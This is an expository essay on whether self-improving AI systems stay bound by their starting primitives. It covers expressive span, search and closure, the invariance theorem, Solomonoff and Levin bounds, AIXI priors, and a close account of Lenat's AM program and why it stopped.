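# Learned representations and fixed primitive vocabularies in self-improving systems

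## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A self-improving system is a program whose own results change how it handles later problems. One way to build such a system is to let it form concepts, which means defining new operations or categories and then using them in later work. Researchers have built programs of this sort since the 1970s, using hand-written rules, search over computer code and, more recently, large language models. They all had to start from something that people supplied. It is an old question in artificial intelligence whether that starting material permanently limits a system, and the answer may well differ from system to system.

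A program might start with a few operations on lists. It can take the first item, drop the first item, join two lists, test two lists for equality, and repeat a step. It makes new operations by combining these, and might soon make a test for whether two lists have the same length. Douglas Lenat wrote AM in 1976 to build mathematical concepts out of Lisp code, and it worked in much this way. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes it as enlarging its own vocabulary of objects and operators. However many operations such a program adds, each can be rewritten using only the ones it started with.

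In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a small neural network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each fact was a triple made up of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network received the first two and had to produce the third. Its input had one unit for each of 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships, so nothing in the input marked anybody as Italian or as a grandparent. After training on 100 of the 104 triples, the network also got the remaining four right. Of the six internal units that received the people's names, one mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had specified these features; they emerged from a training procedure that adjusts numbers to reduce errors.

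The network may have escaped the list program's limit by building its own features. But generation was already implicit in the triples, since a father is always one generation above his child. If the triples had paired people at random, a generation unit would not have reduced the error. The question is whether a network that builds its own features escapes the limit, or whether its training data become a new fixed vocabulary.

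Researchers currently disagree about whether later training can give a language model abilities that pretraining, the first and largest stage, did not. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats pretraining as the "true ceiling" on performance. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which later training produced new abilities, but only on tasks that the early data covered thinly, and only when the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could already do.

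### Addition, doubling, multiplication

A *primitive* is an operation, symbol or feature that a system starts with and does not construct. Suppose a system starts with addition, the numbers 0 and 1, and two whole-number inputs, x and y. It can define doubling as x + x. Doubling is then an *abstraction*, a named, reusable piece of code or concept that the system defines from primitives or earlier abstractions. The system's *vocabulary* consists of its primitives, which stay fixed, and its abstractions, which it can add to.

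The *expressive span* is everything that the primitives can express in combinations of any finite length. Naming an abstraction such as "double x" adds nothing to the span, because x + x can replace it wherever it occurs. The span of addition includes three times x but not the product of x and y. Every expression that uses only addition amounts to a fixed number of x's plus a fixed number of y's plus a constant. Doubling both inputs at most doubles the value of such an expression but quadruples the product, so no such expression can equal the product.

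With one more primitive, which repeats an operation a given number of times, the system can multiply x by y by starting at 0 and adding x to the total y times. A *universal language* lets a programmer write every computable function. A handful of ordinary constructions is enough to make a language universal, including repetition that continues until some test succeeds. Universal languages differ in *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a given thing down, but for any two of them the difference is provably bounded by a constant.

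*Search cost* is the computation needed to find a given expression in the current vocabulary, which span does not measure. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a system that learns to write programs, gives a rule of thumb for it. Search cost is roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each point. For example, multiplying x by 64 using only addition takes 64 copies of x and 63 plus signs, or 127 symbols. If x and the plus sign are the only choices at each point, the rule gives 2¹²⁷ candidates, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Once the system has a name for doubling, the same function is six doublings applied to x. This takes seven symbols with three choices for each, so the rule gives 3⁷, or 2,187, candidates.

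Adding the abstraction left the span unchanged but made a hopeless search trivial. *Library learning* means adding abstractions to a language by extracting them from solutions already found, and the main reason to do it is to make search easier in this way. Ellis and colleagues point out that each new name reduces the depth of the search but increases its breadth. An abstraction that doesn't shorten any solution the system needs therefore makes every search somewhat slower.

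The last term, *closure*, comes from *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), an analysis of AM and its successors. It is the property that newly formed concepts can serve as inputs to the process that forms concepts. For example, a rule that repeats a two-input operation can make multiplication from addition, then exponentiation from multiplication, and so on. But if the programmer wrote the rule to recognise only the code for addition, it produces multiplication once and never runs again, even though multiplication is a sound concept. Haase argued that a fault of this kind in one of AM's rules contributed to the program's eventual halt.

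Closure also enlarges the search. Without it, Haase notes, the number of possible new definitions is a polynomial in the number of starting concepts, small enough to list. For example, a rule that combines two concepts gives 100 ordered pairs from ten concepts. If the results can be reused, the next round has up to 110 concepts and 12,100 pairs. The number grows faster with each round, so a system that can build on its own concepts needs a way to ignore most of them.

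An earlier memo, Haase (1986), also titled *Discovery Systems*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of learning program. "Acquisitive" programs learn new descriptions within a space whose form never changes, while "inquisitive" programs extend the vocabulary of their search as they search. Closure is a requirement for inquisitive programs.

### Three ways in which a vocabulary can limit a system

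The arithmetic example contains three different failures, and people who say a system "cannot go beyond its primitives" may mean any of them.

A system reaches a *limit of expression* when no combination of its primitives yields a given concept. For example, a system that has only addition cannot express multiplication. Overcoming the limit requires a new primitive; more computation or a better search does not help.

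A *limit of search* applies when the concept lies inside the span but the system cannot find it with a feasible amount of computation. One example is multiplying by 64 using only addition. A faster machine helps a little, but good guidance or a well-chosen abstraction can help much more.

A system has a *limit of closure* when it finds a concept but cannot build on it. For example, the rule that runs once stops at multiplication, even though exponentiation is within the span and only one step away. A machine a million times faster would stop at the same place. The remedy is to rewrite the process that forms concepts.

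The first two have a formal precedent in Wiggins (2006), *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, which separates the rules that define which concepts belong to a domain from the rules by which a particular agent moves through it. In his example, an expert organist and a beginning student who both harmonise a chorale in the style of Bach follow the same rules of style but use different techniques. If the domain contains no valuable concepts, Wiggins calls this "conceptual uninspiration", and the remedy is to change the domain or the standard of value. If the domain contains valuable concepts but the agent's technique never reaches them, he calls this "generative uninspiration", and the usual remedy is to change the technique.

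The match is close but imperfect. Wiggins's formula lets the agent run forever, so a concept that takes 10³⁸ steps to reach still counts as reachable, even though that many steps would be impractical on a real computer. A fault of closure would fall under generative uninspiration, along with every other defect of technique. It deserves a separate name because a larger computing budget can relieve a limit of search but not a limit of closure.

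A single system can run into more than one of these limits, and removing one may expose another. Restoring closure, as the count of pairs suggests, often turns a system that had stopped into one that generates too many candidates to search. For every system from AM onwards, we therefore need to establish which of the three limits applied, and each limit calls for a different kind of evidence. A proof can establish a limit of expression. Evidence for a limit of search is a solution that can be expressed in the primitives but that the system failed to find within its budget. We can identify a limit of closure by examining what the concept-forming process accepts as input.

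### Neural networks, tokens, pretraining and reinforcement learning

A neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable *weight*, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function. Training compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A *feature* is a quantity that the network computes from its input and uses in later computation, such as which generation of a family a person belongs to. Features serve some of the same purposes as abstractions, but they have no names or explicit definitions. A network also has primitives, which are the weighted sum, the fixed function, and the form in which the input arrives.

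Even addition can be learned in such a system. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work in which Nanda and colleagues analysed small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face and nine plus five makes two. The networks represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by adding angles, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. The networks developed this method while training on examples the designers supplied.

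A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of *tokens*. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a list that the developers fix before training. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. It generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, appending it to the sequence and repeating.

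*Pretraining* adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in text, today trillions of tokens of prose, code, mathematical proofs and other material. The mix of data is the *pretraining distribution*, and the resulting model, before any reinforcement learning, is the *base model*.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from scored attempts at a problem rather than from prediction. A checker or a rule scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Usually, a stage of training on worked examples comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reproduces this sequence on a small scale with chess. Reinforcement learning can also start from random weights, with no pretraining, as in programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves. Either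 way, if only a correct final result is rewarded and every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and training has no attempt to make more probable.

The line between expression and search is harder to draw in a language model than in arithmetic, because a base model gives some probability, however tiny, to every sequence of tokens it has room to write. Taken literally, its span includes every proof short enough to fit, but this is not useful to know when the model has almost no chance of producing a given proof. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, notes that a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, and therefore asks whether the model succeeds within a feasible budget. Qu separately tests whether the model can carry out each component step when prompted for that step alone.

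A model can learn individual operations without being able to combine them. Qu trained three small language models on two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. Each model then performed either operation almost perfectly when asked for it alone. But on 150 new problems that mixed the two in chains of two to four steps, no model solved a single problem in 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third got about 48 percent of attempts right. The third improved because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, as recorded in its logs.

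All three models had both of the primitives the task required, so their initial failure looks like a limit of search, and a few chance successes were enough for one model to overcome it. This is easy to diagnose because Qu designed the task and knew its primitives in advance. Nobody has such a list for a large model working on real mathematics, and a skill that seems to be missing may be one the model has but the test failed to elicit.

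## Universal languages and the invariance theorem

In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner can acquire a language more powerful than the one in which it frames its hypotheses. He was writing about the human mind, but his argument applies to any system that learns by proposing hypotheses and testing them against data. If he was right, a self-improving system cannot learn to express anything that it could not already express at the start.

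Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reconstruct the argument as a dilemma in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*. To learn a concept, the learner has to state a hypothesis about what the concept is, using only its existing language. If the concept is a combination of concepts the learner already has, the learner can state the hypothesis, but the concept was already in the span of that language. If the concept is a new primitive, no combination of existing concepts expresses it, so the learner cannot state the hypothesis it would need to test.

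Suppose a system that has only addition must infer a rule from two examples: 3 and 4 give 12, and 2 and 5 give 10. The rule is multiplication, which the system cannot express. It might settle on 2x + 6, where x is the first number, which fits both examples but fails for 1 and 1. Further examples will eventually eliminate every hypothesis the system can express, but they will not make it able to express multiplication.

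Rule and Piantadosi point out that the argument also applies to neural networks. The designer chooses the number of weights and how they connect, which determines the functions the network can compute. Training selects one of those functions.

*No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism* (Japola-DesVergnes, 2013) summarises Fodor's view in 1975 and 1980 that hypothesis testing can produce only complex concepts, so a learner must get simple ones in some other way. In 1981 Fodor added that almost every concept with a single-word name is simple, since every attempt to define such words in terms of others had failed. He concluded that people do not learn even a concept like CARBURETOR, although he admitted that he was not convinced. This later conclusion is about how large the starting vocabulary must be, so someone can reject it and still accept that learning never enlarges the span.

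### Carey's and Piantadosi's replies

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejects the claim about the span. Her main example is how children learn to count. A child first memorises "one, two, three, four" as a list of words without meaning. The child has a separate way of representing small sets of objects, and gradually matches the first few words to sets of the right size. Eventually the child infers from this pattern that the next word in the list goes with a set that has one more object. This gives the child concepts of numbers far larger than any set it could represent before.

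Carey (2014) calls this process Quinean bootstrapping and presents it as an answer to Fodor's challenge to show how learning could increase expressive power. She concedes to Fodor that children begin with rich conceptual representations.

The philosopher Georges Rey objected that the child must already have been able to express the natural numbers. In his view, bootstrapping expands what the child can use but not what the child could in principle express. Carey answered that if having a concept means only having the potential to develop it, then everyone has every concept at birth, which is "unproblematic, but empty".

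Rey seems to be right about the span. Anyone who writes a program that bootstraps has to specify which analogies it can draw. Carey does not specify them, and Rule and Piantadosi note that related proposals specify them with a formal language whose primitives define all the possible outcomes. But Carey has identified an improvement in the learner's search, which makes usable the concepts that were expressible but out of reach.

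Piantadosi (2020), in *The computational origin of representation*, instead accepts a fixed span and argues that a tiny starting vocabulary is enough. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes how he represents a wide range of concepts using just two operations from combinatory logic, S and K. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, x, y and z, applies x to z and y to z, and then applies the first result to the second.

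These operations have no obvious connection with any human concept, but they can be combined to represent familiar ones. K can stand for "true", because it picks the first of two options. S K can stand for "false", because S K a b becomes K b (a b), which is b, the second option. With "true" and "false" a programmer can build if-then choices, then numbers and lists, and eventually any computable function. S and K therefore form a universal language.

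Rule and Piantadosi argue that a mind with a universal language has no expressive power left to gain, assuming that every concept is a computation. Fodor's conclusion about the span still holds, but it has little force because the span includes everything computable. A learner can construct CARBURETOR, so the concept doesn't have to be innate. Piantadosi concedes that something has to be there at the start. In slides for a talk at the Collège de France, Piantadosi (2019) says that nature supplies the primitives and the means of inference, while experience drives the creation of particular representations.

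According to the survey, Piantadosi's method has to work out new encodings for each domain and cannot reuse old ones, so a concept built for arithmetic does not help with text editing. A universal base removes the limit on what a system can express, but the limits of search and closure remain.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Two languages with the same span can differ enormously in how much information they need to specify a given thing. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors. They estimate that typing out *The Hobbit* on a keyboard takes about 587,000 bits of information from the typist. If the word processor also had nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which inserted one chapter, the user would only have to press them in the right order, which takes about 57 bits. Both programs can produce exactly the same texts. Rule and Piantadosi propose to treat possession of a concept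 as a matter of degree, measured as the total information in the concept minus the information that the learner must still get from outside.

One standard measure of the total is *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a machine U (a programming language together with whatever runs it) and a string of bits x, K_U(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. A string of a million zeros has low complexity on any ordinary machine, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter program.

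No algorithm can compute K_U(x) for every x, because some shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will eventually print x. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that running all programs in parallel and keeping track of the shortest one that has printed x so far nevertheless gives an upper bound that improves over time.

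### The invariance theorem and its proof

The choice of machine clearly affects the result, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V. This is a program p such that U, given p followed by any program q, produces the same result as V given q alone. Suppose p has length c, and q is the shortest program that prints x on V, with length K_V(x). Then p followed by q prints x on U and has length c + K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than this, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c. The same interpreter works for every x, so c does not depend on x. Exchanging U and V gives the inequality in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

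The proof requires U not only to compute every computable function but also to accept V's programs unchanged, with no extra length per bit. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* shows that lambda calculus, a universal language that many programming languages draw on, fails this second condition. Its notation expands every string slightly, so the overhead grows with the length of the string, but the theorem requires a constant overhead.

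A fixed c hardly matters for long strings, but the theorem doesn't limit how large c can be. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, which starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million random bits. A second machine prints s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the second machine ignores that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is therefore also universal, but the complexity of s is 1 on it and about a million on the ordinary machine. The same construction works for any string, so every string has a one-bit program on some universal machine.

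No machine can give every string a short program. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so on any machine fewer than 2ᵏ strings have complexity below k. In Müller's example, giving s a short program adds one bit to the description of every other string. Adding an abstraction to a library involves the same tradeoff.

### The cost of the constant in data

A self-improving system starts with one language, but the concepts it needs may have shorter descriptions in another. The theorem limits the difference in length to c bits. How serious this is depends on whether the system needs extra data or extra computation to make up for those bits.

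In the 1960s and 1970s, Ray Solomonoff developed an ideal method of prediction that shows how much data a predictor needs. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining the predictions of every possible program. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The method discards any program whose output doesn't match the data.

Suppose a K-bit program generates the sequence exactly, and the predictor always guesses the bit with more of the remaining weight behind it. Each wrong guess then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, the weight of the correct program, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes over the whole infinite sequence. If the correct program needs a c-bit interpreter in front of it, the limit becomes K + c.

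Solomonoff also proved a bound for sequences that contain randomness. Here the error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of the next bit. The expected total error is at most K × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K, where K is now the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities. A c-bit interpreter therefore adds about 0.35c to the bound, so a 1,000-bit interpreter adds about 350.

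A forecast of 50 percent for a bit that is certain has a squared error of 0.25, so 350 is the total squared error of 1,400 such forecasts. This is negligible for a system that sees billions of observations, but a bound of 350 or more guarantees nothing for a system with only a few dozen examples. No single prediction can have a squared error above 1, so the first 350 predictions can't exceed the bound, however wrong they are.

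### The cost of the constant in computation

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because it involves every program, including those that never finish. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search method that a computer can run, for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program 2⁻ⁿ of the total time. If an n-bit program produces and checks a solution in t steps, Levin search finds that solution within about 2ⁿ × t steps.

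Suppose the program needs a c-bit interpreter in front of it. The program's share of the time falls by a factor of 2ᶜ, so the bound on the search grows by the same factor, not counting any slowdown from the interpreter itself. For 100 bits the factor is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A one-second bound becomes about three trillion times the age of the universe. The same 100 bits add only about 35 to Solomonoff's error bound.

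This difference explains why a system can have a universal language and still depend heavily on its primitives. As programs get longer, the data needed grows in proportion to the extra bits, while the computation needed grows exponentially. Library learning in effect changes the language to suit the problems. Adding a name that shortens a needed program by 20 bits lowers the bound on the computation needed to find it by a factor of about a million.

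A system that saves the interpreter under a short name avoids most of the extra search time on later problems. Plain Levin search saves nothing between problems, so the full slowdown factor applies to each new one.

Both figures are upper bounds, and the actual difference in program length may be far smaller. The proof of invariance uses a complete interpreter for the other language, but there may be a much shorter direct program. In Müller's example, the constant for running the rigged machine on the ordinary one is about a million bits, because the interpreter has to contain s. But for every string except s, the ordinary machine's shortest program is one bit shorter than the rigged machine's. A large constant therefore doesn't show that a system's primitives are a handicap on the problems it meets. Showing that requires an experiment, such as running the same search with two sets of primitives.

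### The search for a natural machine

The constant would be less of a problem if mathematicians could agree on one natural machine as the reference. Müller tried to find a principled way to weight the machines. He reasoned that rigged machines are hard to emulate, because any emulator has to include the rigged content, so a process in which machines emulate one another at random should rarely reach them.

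Müller considered feeding random bits to a universal machine. A machine that has read one bit of its program is itself a machine, possibly a different one, so each bit moves the process from one machine to another. Müller considered only the moves that lead to universal machines. If the process visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, that frequency would measure how natural the machine is. An average of complexities weighted by these frequencies would then not depend on the choice of any single machine.

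Müller proved that no such frequencies exist. He constructed an infinite chain of universal machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so a process that enters at the start has at least a 29 percent chance of following the chain forever. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but someone has to choose which set to use.

Müller also gave a more general reason for the failure. If we relabel the outputs of any machine that seems natural by a reversible rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s, we have as much reason to call the new machine natural. Relabelling only encodes the same objects differently, as when two physicists record the positions and velocities of gas particles in different orders. Müller concludes that all attempts to remove the constants must fail. He has proved this for his own method, but for other methods he relies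 on this symmetry argument, which is persuasive but not a proof.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a more modest criterion, under which a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter object in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

### Agents that choose their own data

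Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Its initial weighting of these environments, called its *prior*, favours those with shorter programs on some universal machine. There is no invariance theorem for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can permanently harm the agent's performance.

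One construction starts from any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) and builds a universal machine whose prior gives great weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. With this "dogmatic" prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward from doing so. Its observations never provide evidence against this penalty, because the environment looks normal to an agent that never deviates.

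For example, suppose AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then continues to get only one in three right, although guessing at random would get half right.

Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a bad prior because it receives the next bit regardless of what it predicted, and each mistake reduces the weight of the programs that predicted wrongly. AIXI's actions, however, determine what it observes, so it may never receive the observation that would correct its prior.

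Requiring short interpreters doesn't exclude such machines. If the small reward is one thousandth of the maximum, the dogmatic machine can run the original one with an interpreter of at most 10 bits. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the original machine can run the dogmatic one with an interpreter that contains little more than a description of the policy, which may be as simple as doing nothing.

This failure occurs because the agent lacks data that it could have collected. The cause is not limited expression, since every computable environment has positive weight in the prior, or limited search, since AIXI has unlimited computation by definition. A self-improving program that picks its own practice problems may be vulnerable to the same failure, and the invariance theorem does not rule this out.

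Leike and Hutter note that adding deliberate exploration helps. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores in this way, and its average performance approaches the best possible on any universal machine, but it has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

### Languages that are not universal

The constant in the invariance theorem exists only if U can run an interpreter for V. In the language that has only addition, the shortest description of the product of x and y is effectively infinitely long. Fodor's argument applies in full here, so the missing primitive has to come from outside the system, for example from a programmer.

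Two restricted languages cannot always be ranked by expressive power. A language with only addition can express x + y but not the product, and the reverse is true of a language with only multiplication. Such languages have to be compared one concept at a time.

Some designers restrict a language so that every program halts and a search never gets stuck in an endless loop. Müller notes that the set of machines that always halt has no universal member. To see why, suppose that U always halts and can run every other always-halting machine, given the right interpreter. Define a machine D that takes a string t, runs U on t followed by t, and returns a different answer from U's. D always halts because U does, so U must have an interpreter p for it. Then U, given p followed by p, must return D's answer for p. But D's answer for p was defined to differ from what U returns on that input, so U cannot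 exist. A language whose programs all halt is therefore not universal, and the invariance theorem does not apply to it.

Real computers have finite memory, so none is strictly universal. Rule and Piantadosi describe a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time. It cannot express a concept that takes six primitives unless it first names two groups of three, which lets it express the concept with two symbols. Naming therefore increases what a system can express under a fixed limit on length, although it leaves the span unchanged. Fodor accepted that such limits exist but regarded them as theoretically uninteresting, because his argument was about minds with unlimited resources. Any program on a real machine has such limits, however, and some neural network architectures are also not universal because they allow only a fixed number of steps for each input.

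## AM, 1976: mathematical concepts built from Lisp code

AM wrote its concepts in Lisp, a universal language, so it could express any computable concept. But it made all its well-known discoveries in runs of about an hour, then stopped producing good ideas. Over the following decade, its author and others gave several explanations for why it stopped.

Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts. Most concerned sets, other collections and operations on them, such as joining two collections or testing two objects for equality. AM started with no concept of number or proof. It stored each concept as a *frame*, a record with about 25 named slots for such things as its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. Most slots started empty, and all AM did was pick a slot and try to fill it. Sometimes this produced a new concept,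 which got its own frame with empty slots to fill.

Lenat also wrote about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to guide this work. One of them is that if ten times as many objects fail a yes-or-no test as pass it, a weaker version of the test may be more interesting. Lenat attached each heuristic to the most general concept it suited, and it then applied to every special case of that concept. According to *Results* (1976), a draft chapter of the thesis, 121 of the heuristics belonged to the most general concept, "Any-concept", while the operation of inserting an item into a set had none of its own.

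The heuristics also added tasks, such as "fill in examples of sets", to a list called the *agenda*, with reasons attached to each. AM calculated each task's priority from its reasons and did the one with the highest priority next. In a typical run, it carried out about 200 tasks in an hour of processor time.

*Evaluating AM* (1976), another draft chapter, lists the main ways AM made new concepts. AM could weaken a definition, restrict an operation to certain inputs, feed one operation's output into another, run an operation backwards, or repeat it. It could also "coalesce" an operation by giving it the same input twice, which turns multiplication into squaring. Many of these were small changes to a few lines of Lisp.

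### From list equality to Goldbach's conjecture

*Results* describes one run of AM task by task. AM first gathered examples of its four kinds of collection, including lists, which are ordered, and *bags*, which are unordered but can contain the same item more than once. It then looked for examples of equal objects, found very few, and turned to weaker versions of equality.

A natural Lisp definition of equality for two lists compares their first items and then applies the same definition to the rest, until both lists run out together. Removing the comparison of first items leaves a test for whether the lists have the same length, and removing the step that checks the rest leaves a test for whether they have the same first item. AM produced both tests, along with some useless ones.

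The next step used an operation called CANONIZE, which takes a strict test and a weaker one. It looks for a function f that turns the weaker test into the strict one. Here,

Same-size(x, y) holds exactly when Equal(f(x), f(y)) holds.

AM found a function that replaces every item in a collection with the symbol T. It turns both (cat, dog, pen) and (7, 7, 2) into (T, T, T), so collections of the same size become equal. AM made a concept of the bags that contain only T's, and Lenat renamed it "Numbers".

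AM then restricted its existing bag operations to these new objects, which gave it a good deal of arithmetic:

| Operation on bags | Example | Arithmetic result |
|---|---|---|
| Union | (T, T) and (T, T, T) give (T, T, T, T, T) | Addition |
| Intersection | (T, T) and (T, T, T) give (T, T) | The smaller of two numbers |
| Difference | (T, T, T) without (T, T) gives (T) | Subtraction |
| Deletion of one item | (T, T, T) becomes (T, T) | Subtracting 1 |

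Lenat's choice of starting concepts made this step easy. *Evaluating AM* lists the match between numbers and bags among the program's good analogies, but AM already had bag union and only needed to restrict it. Sets would not have worked, because a set cannot contain T twice.

AM reached multiplication in three ways in this run. It replaced each T in a bag with a copy of a second bag and joined the copies, it repeated addition, and it combined two other operations. AM also repeated multiplication to get exponentiation, but its heuristics found nothing special in the examples.

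AM ran multiplication backwards to get, for each number, all the bags of numbers above 1 that multiply to it. For 12, these are (12), (2, 6), (3, 4) and (2, 2, 3). AM combined this with a union operation to get divisors, then grouped numbers by how many divisors they have. It found that no number has zero divisors and only 1 has exactly one. The numbers with two divisors are the primes. Those with three, such as 4, 9 and 25, all turned out to be squares of primes.

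AM next kept only the factorisations into primes and found exactly one for each number it tried. Lenat renamed this conjecture "the unique factorization theorem". AM also ran addition backwards and found that every even number it tried was a sum of primes, a conjecture Lenat renamed "Goldbach's conjecture".

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of exactly two primes. *Results* defines AM's operation so that the sum may contain any number of primes. Under this definition AM's conjecture is trivial, since every even number is a sum of 2s. Lenat may have omitted a restriction to pairs when he summarised the run, as a footnote to a later step refers to two primes. Either way, calling the result Goldbach's conjecture obscures exactly what AM found.

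Lenat describes these runs as unguided, and AM chose its own tasks. But when its methods for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors were too slow, it prompted the user for better ones. Lenat suspected that he might have unconsciously built a path to results he already knew into his heuristics, so he counted only ideas that were new to him as "ultimate discoveries".

One of AM's ideas was numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM found a regularity in their prime factors, and Lenat worked out a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. Another idea applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry. Any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles from a fixed set, most of which measure a prime number of degrees.

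### Lenat's count of the results

The drafts and the finished thesis give different totals for AM's new concepts. *Evaluating AM*, from June 1976, reports about 100, at least 50 of them defensible and about a dozen significant. Lenat's thesis reports 200, about 130 of them acceptable and about two dozen significant. He calls a concept acceptable if a human mathematician might have considered it, and describes the remaining 60 or 70 as "real losers".

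The later figures probably describe the final version of AM better. *Results*, from August, gives similar estimates of 25 winning, 100 acceptable and 60 losing concepts. These total 185, the difference between AM's 115 starting concepts and its final 300. The thesis still describes half of AM's "adventures" as poorly grounded, which fits the June count better than the final one. All of these figures rest on Lenat's own judgement.

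AM's unsuccessful concepts included an operation that tests whether two objects are equal and then inserts the answer, true or false, into a third. AM also composed the operation of composition with itself, then composed the result with itself, and so on. Lenat counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

He also measured progress in levels, where a new level is a valuable group of concepts defined in terms of the level below. AM advanced from sets to arithmetic and then to primes and divisibility, but no further.

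### Why AM stopped

Lenat's explanation in 1976 was that AM could make new concepts but was poor at making new heuristics. It had specific heuristics for the concepts he had supplied, but fewer of them applied the further a new concept was from these, so AM ended up handling numbers with rules meant for objects of any kind. AM could not easily fix this, because Lenat had written the conditions of his heuristics as free-form Lisp that the program could not readily inspect or alter.

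His experiments show that AM depended heavily on guidance. When he made it choose at random from the top 20 tasks, major discoveries took about three times as long. He then set the worth of every starting concept to the same value, kept every proposed task however poor, and had AM choose at random from the whole agenda. This made AM at least a hundred times slower. Good results were evidently sparse among the things AM could do, so losing guidance could nearly stop its progress.

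In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown still blamed AM's halt on a lack of new heuristics, but they changed their explanation of why it had succeeded. According to Haase's 1986 summary, they argued that Lisp has a mathematical basis, so small changes to a short Lisp definition tend to produce meaningful mathematics. For example, removing either half of the definition of list equality leaves a sensible test. Heuristics are much longer, and similar changes to them rarely produce anything useful. Lenat therefore designed a new language for writing heuristics in AM's successor, EURISKO.

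On this account, some of AM's apparent skill came from how well Lisp matches elementary mathematics. A search that makes small changes may find a concept quickly in one universal language and never reach it in another.

Haase accepted this explanation but thought it incomplete. He noted that multiplication was only one syntactic step from AM's starting concepts, and divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He thought AM's real achievement was defining numbers, then defining primes and marking them as interesting. Each new concept gave the program a smaller and more promising area to search. To explain why AM stopped, one would have to explain why it no longer produced such concepts.

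Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, questioned whether outsiders could settle the matter. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprints in *AM*, they complain of work whose published theory may not match the program in detail. If the thesis did not describe the heuristics that AM ran, nobody could use it to work out which heuristics produced a discovery.

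Lenat conceded much of this. He maintained that he had described the agenda and the rest of the control structure correctly, but admitted that he had not described the rules in enough detail. He had often merged several related rules into one large piece of code, so the 250 or so rules in the thesis corresponded to about 150 in the program. He also said that much of AM's power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, which the thesis barely covered.

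Haase built a prototype of his own program, CYRANO, almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and EURISKO, and it duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. The other half may have depended on undocumented code in AM, or the prototype may have been unfinished.

### Haase's closure argument

By 1987, Haase had developed his objection into the requirement of closure, which is that new concepts must be able to serve as inputs to the process that forms concepts. Without closure, a program with n concepts and operations that combine at most a inputs has roughly nᵃ possible definitions. AM's 115 starting concepts give 13,225 ordered pairs for an operation that takes two inputs, and about 1.5 million triples for one that takes three.

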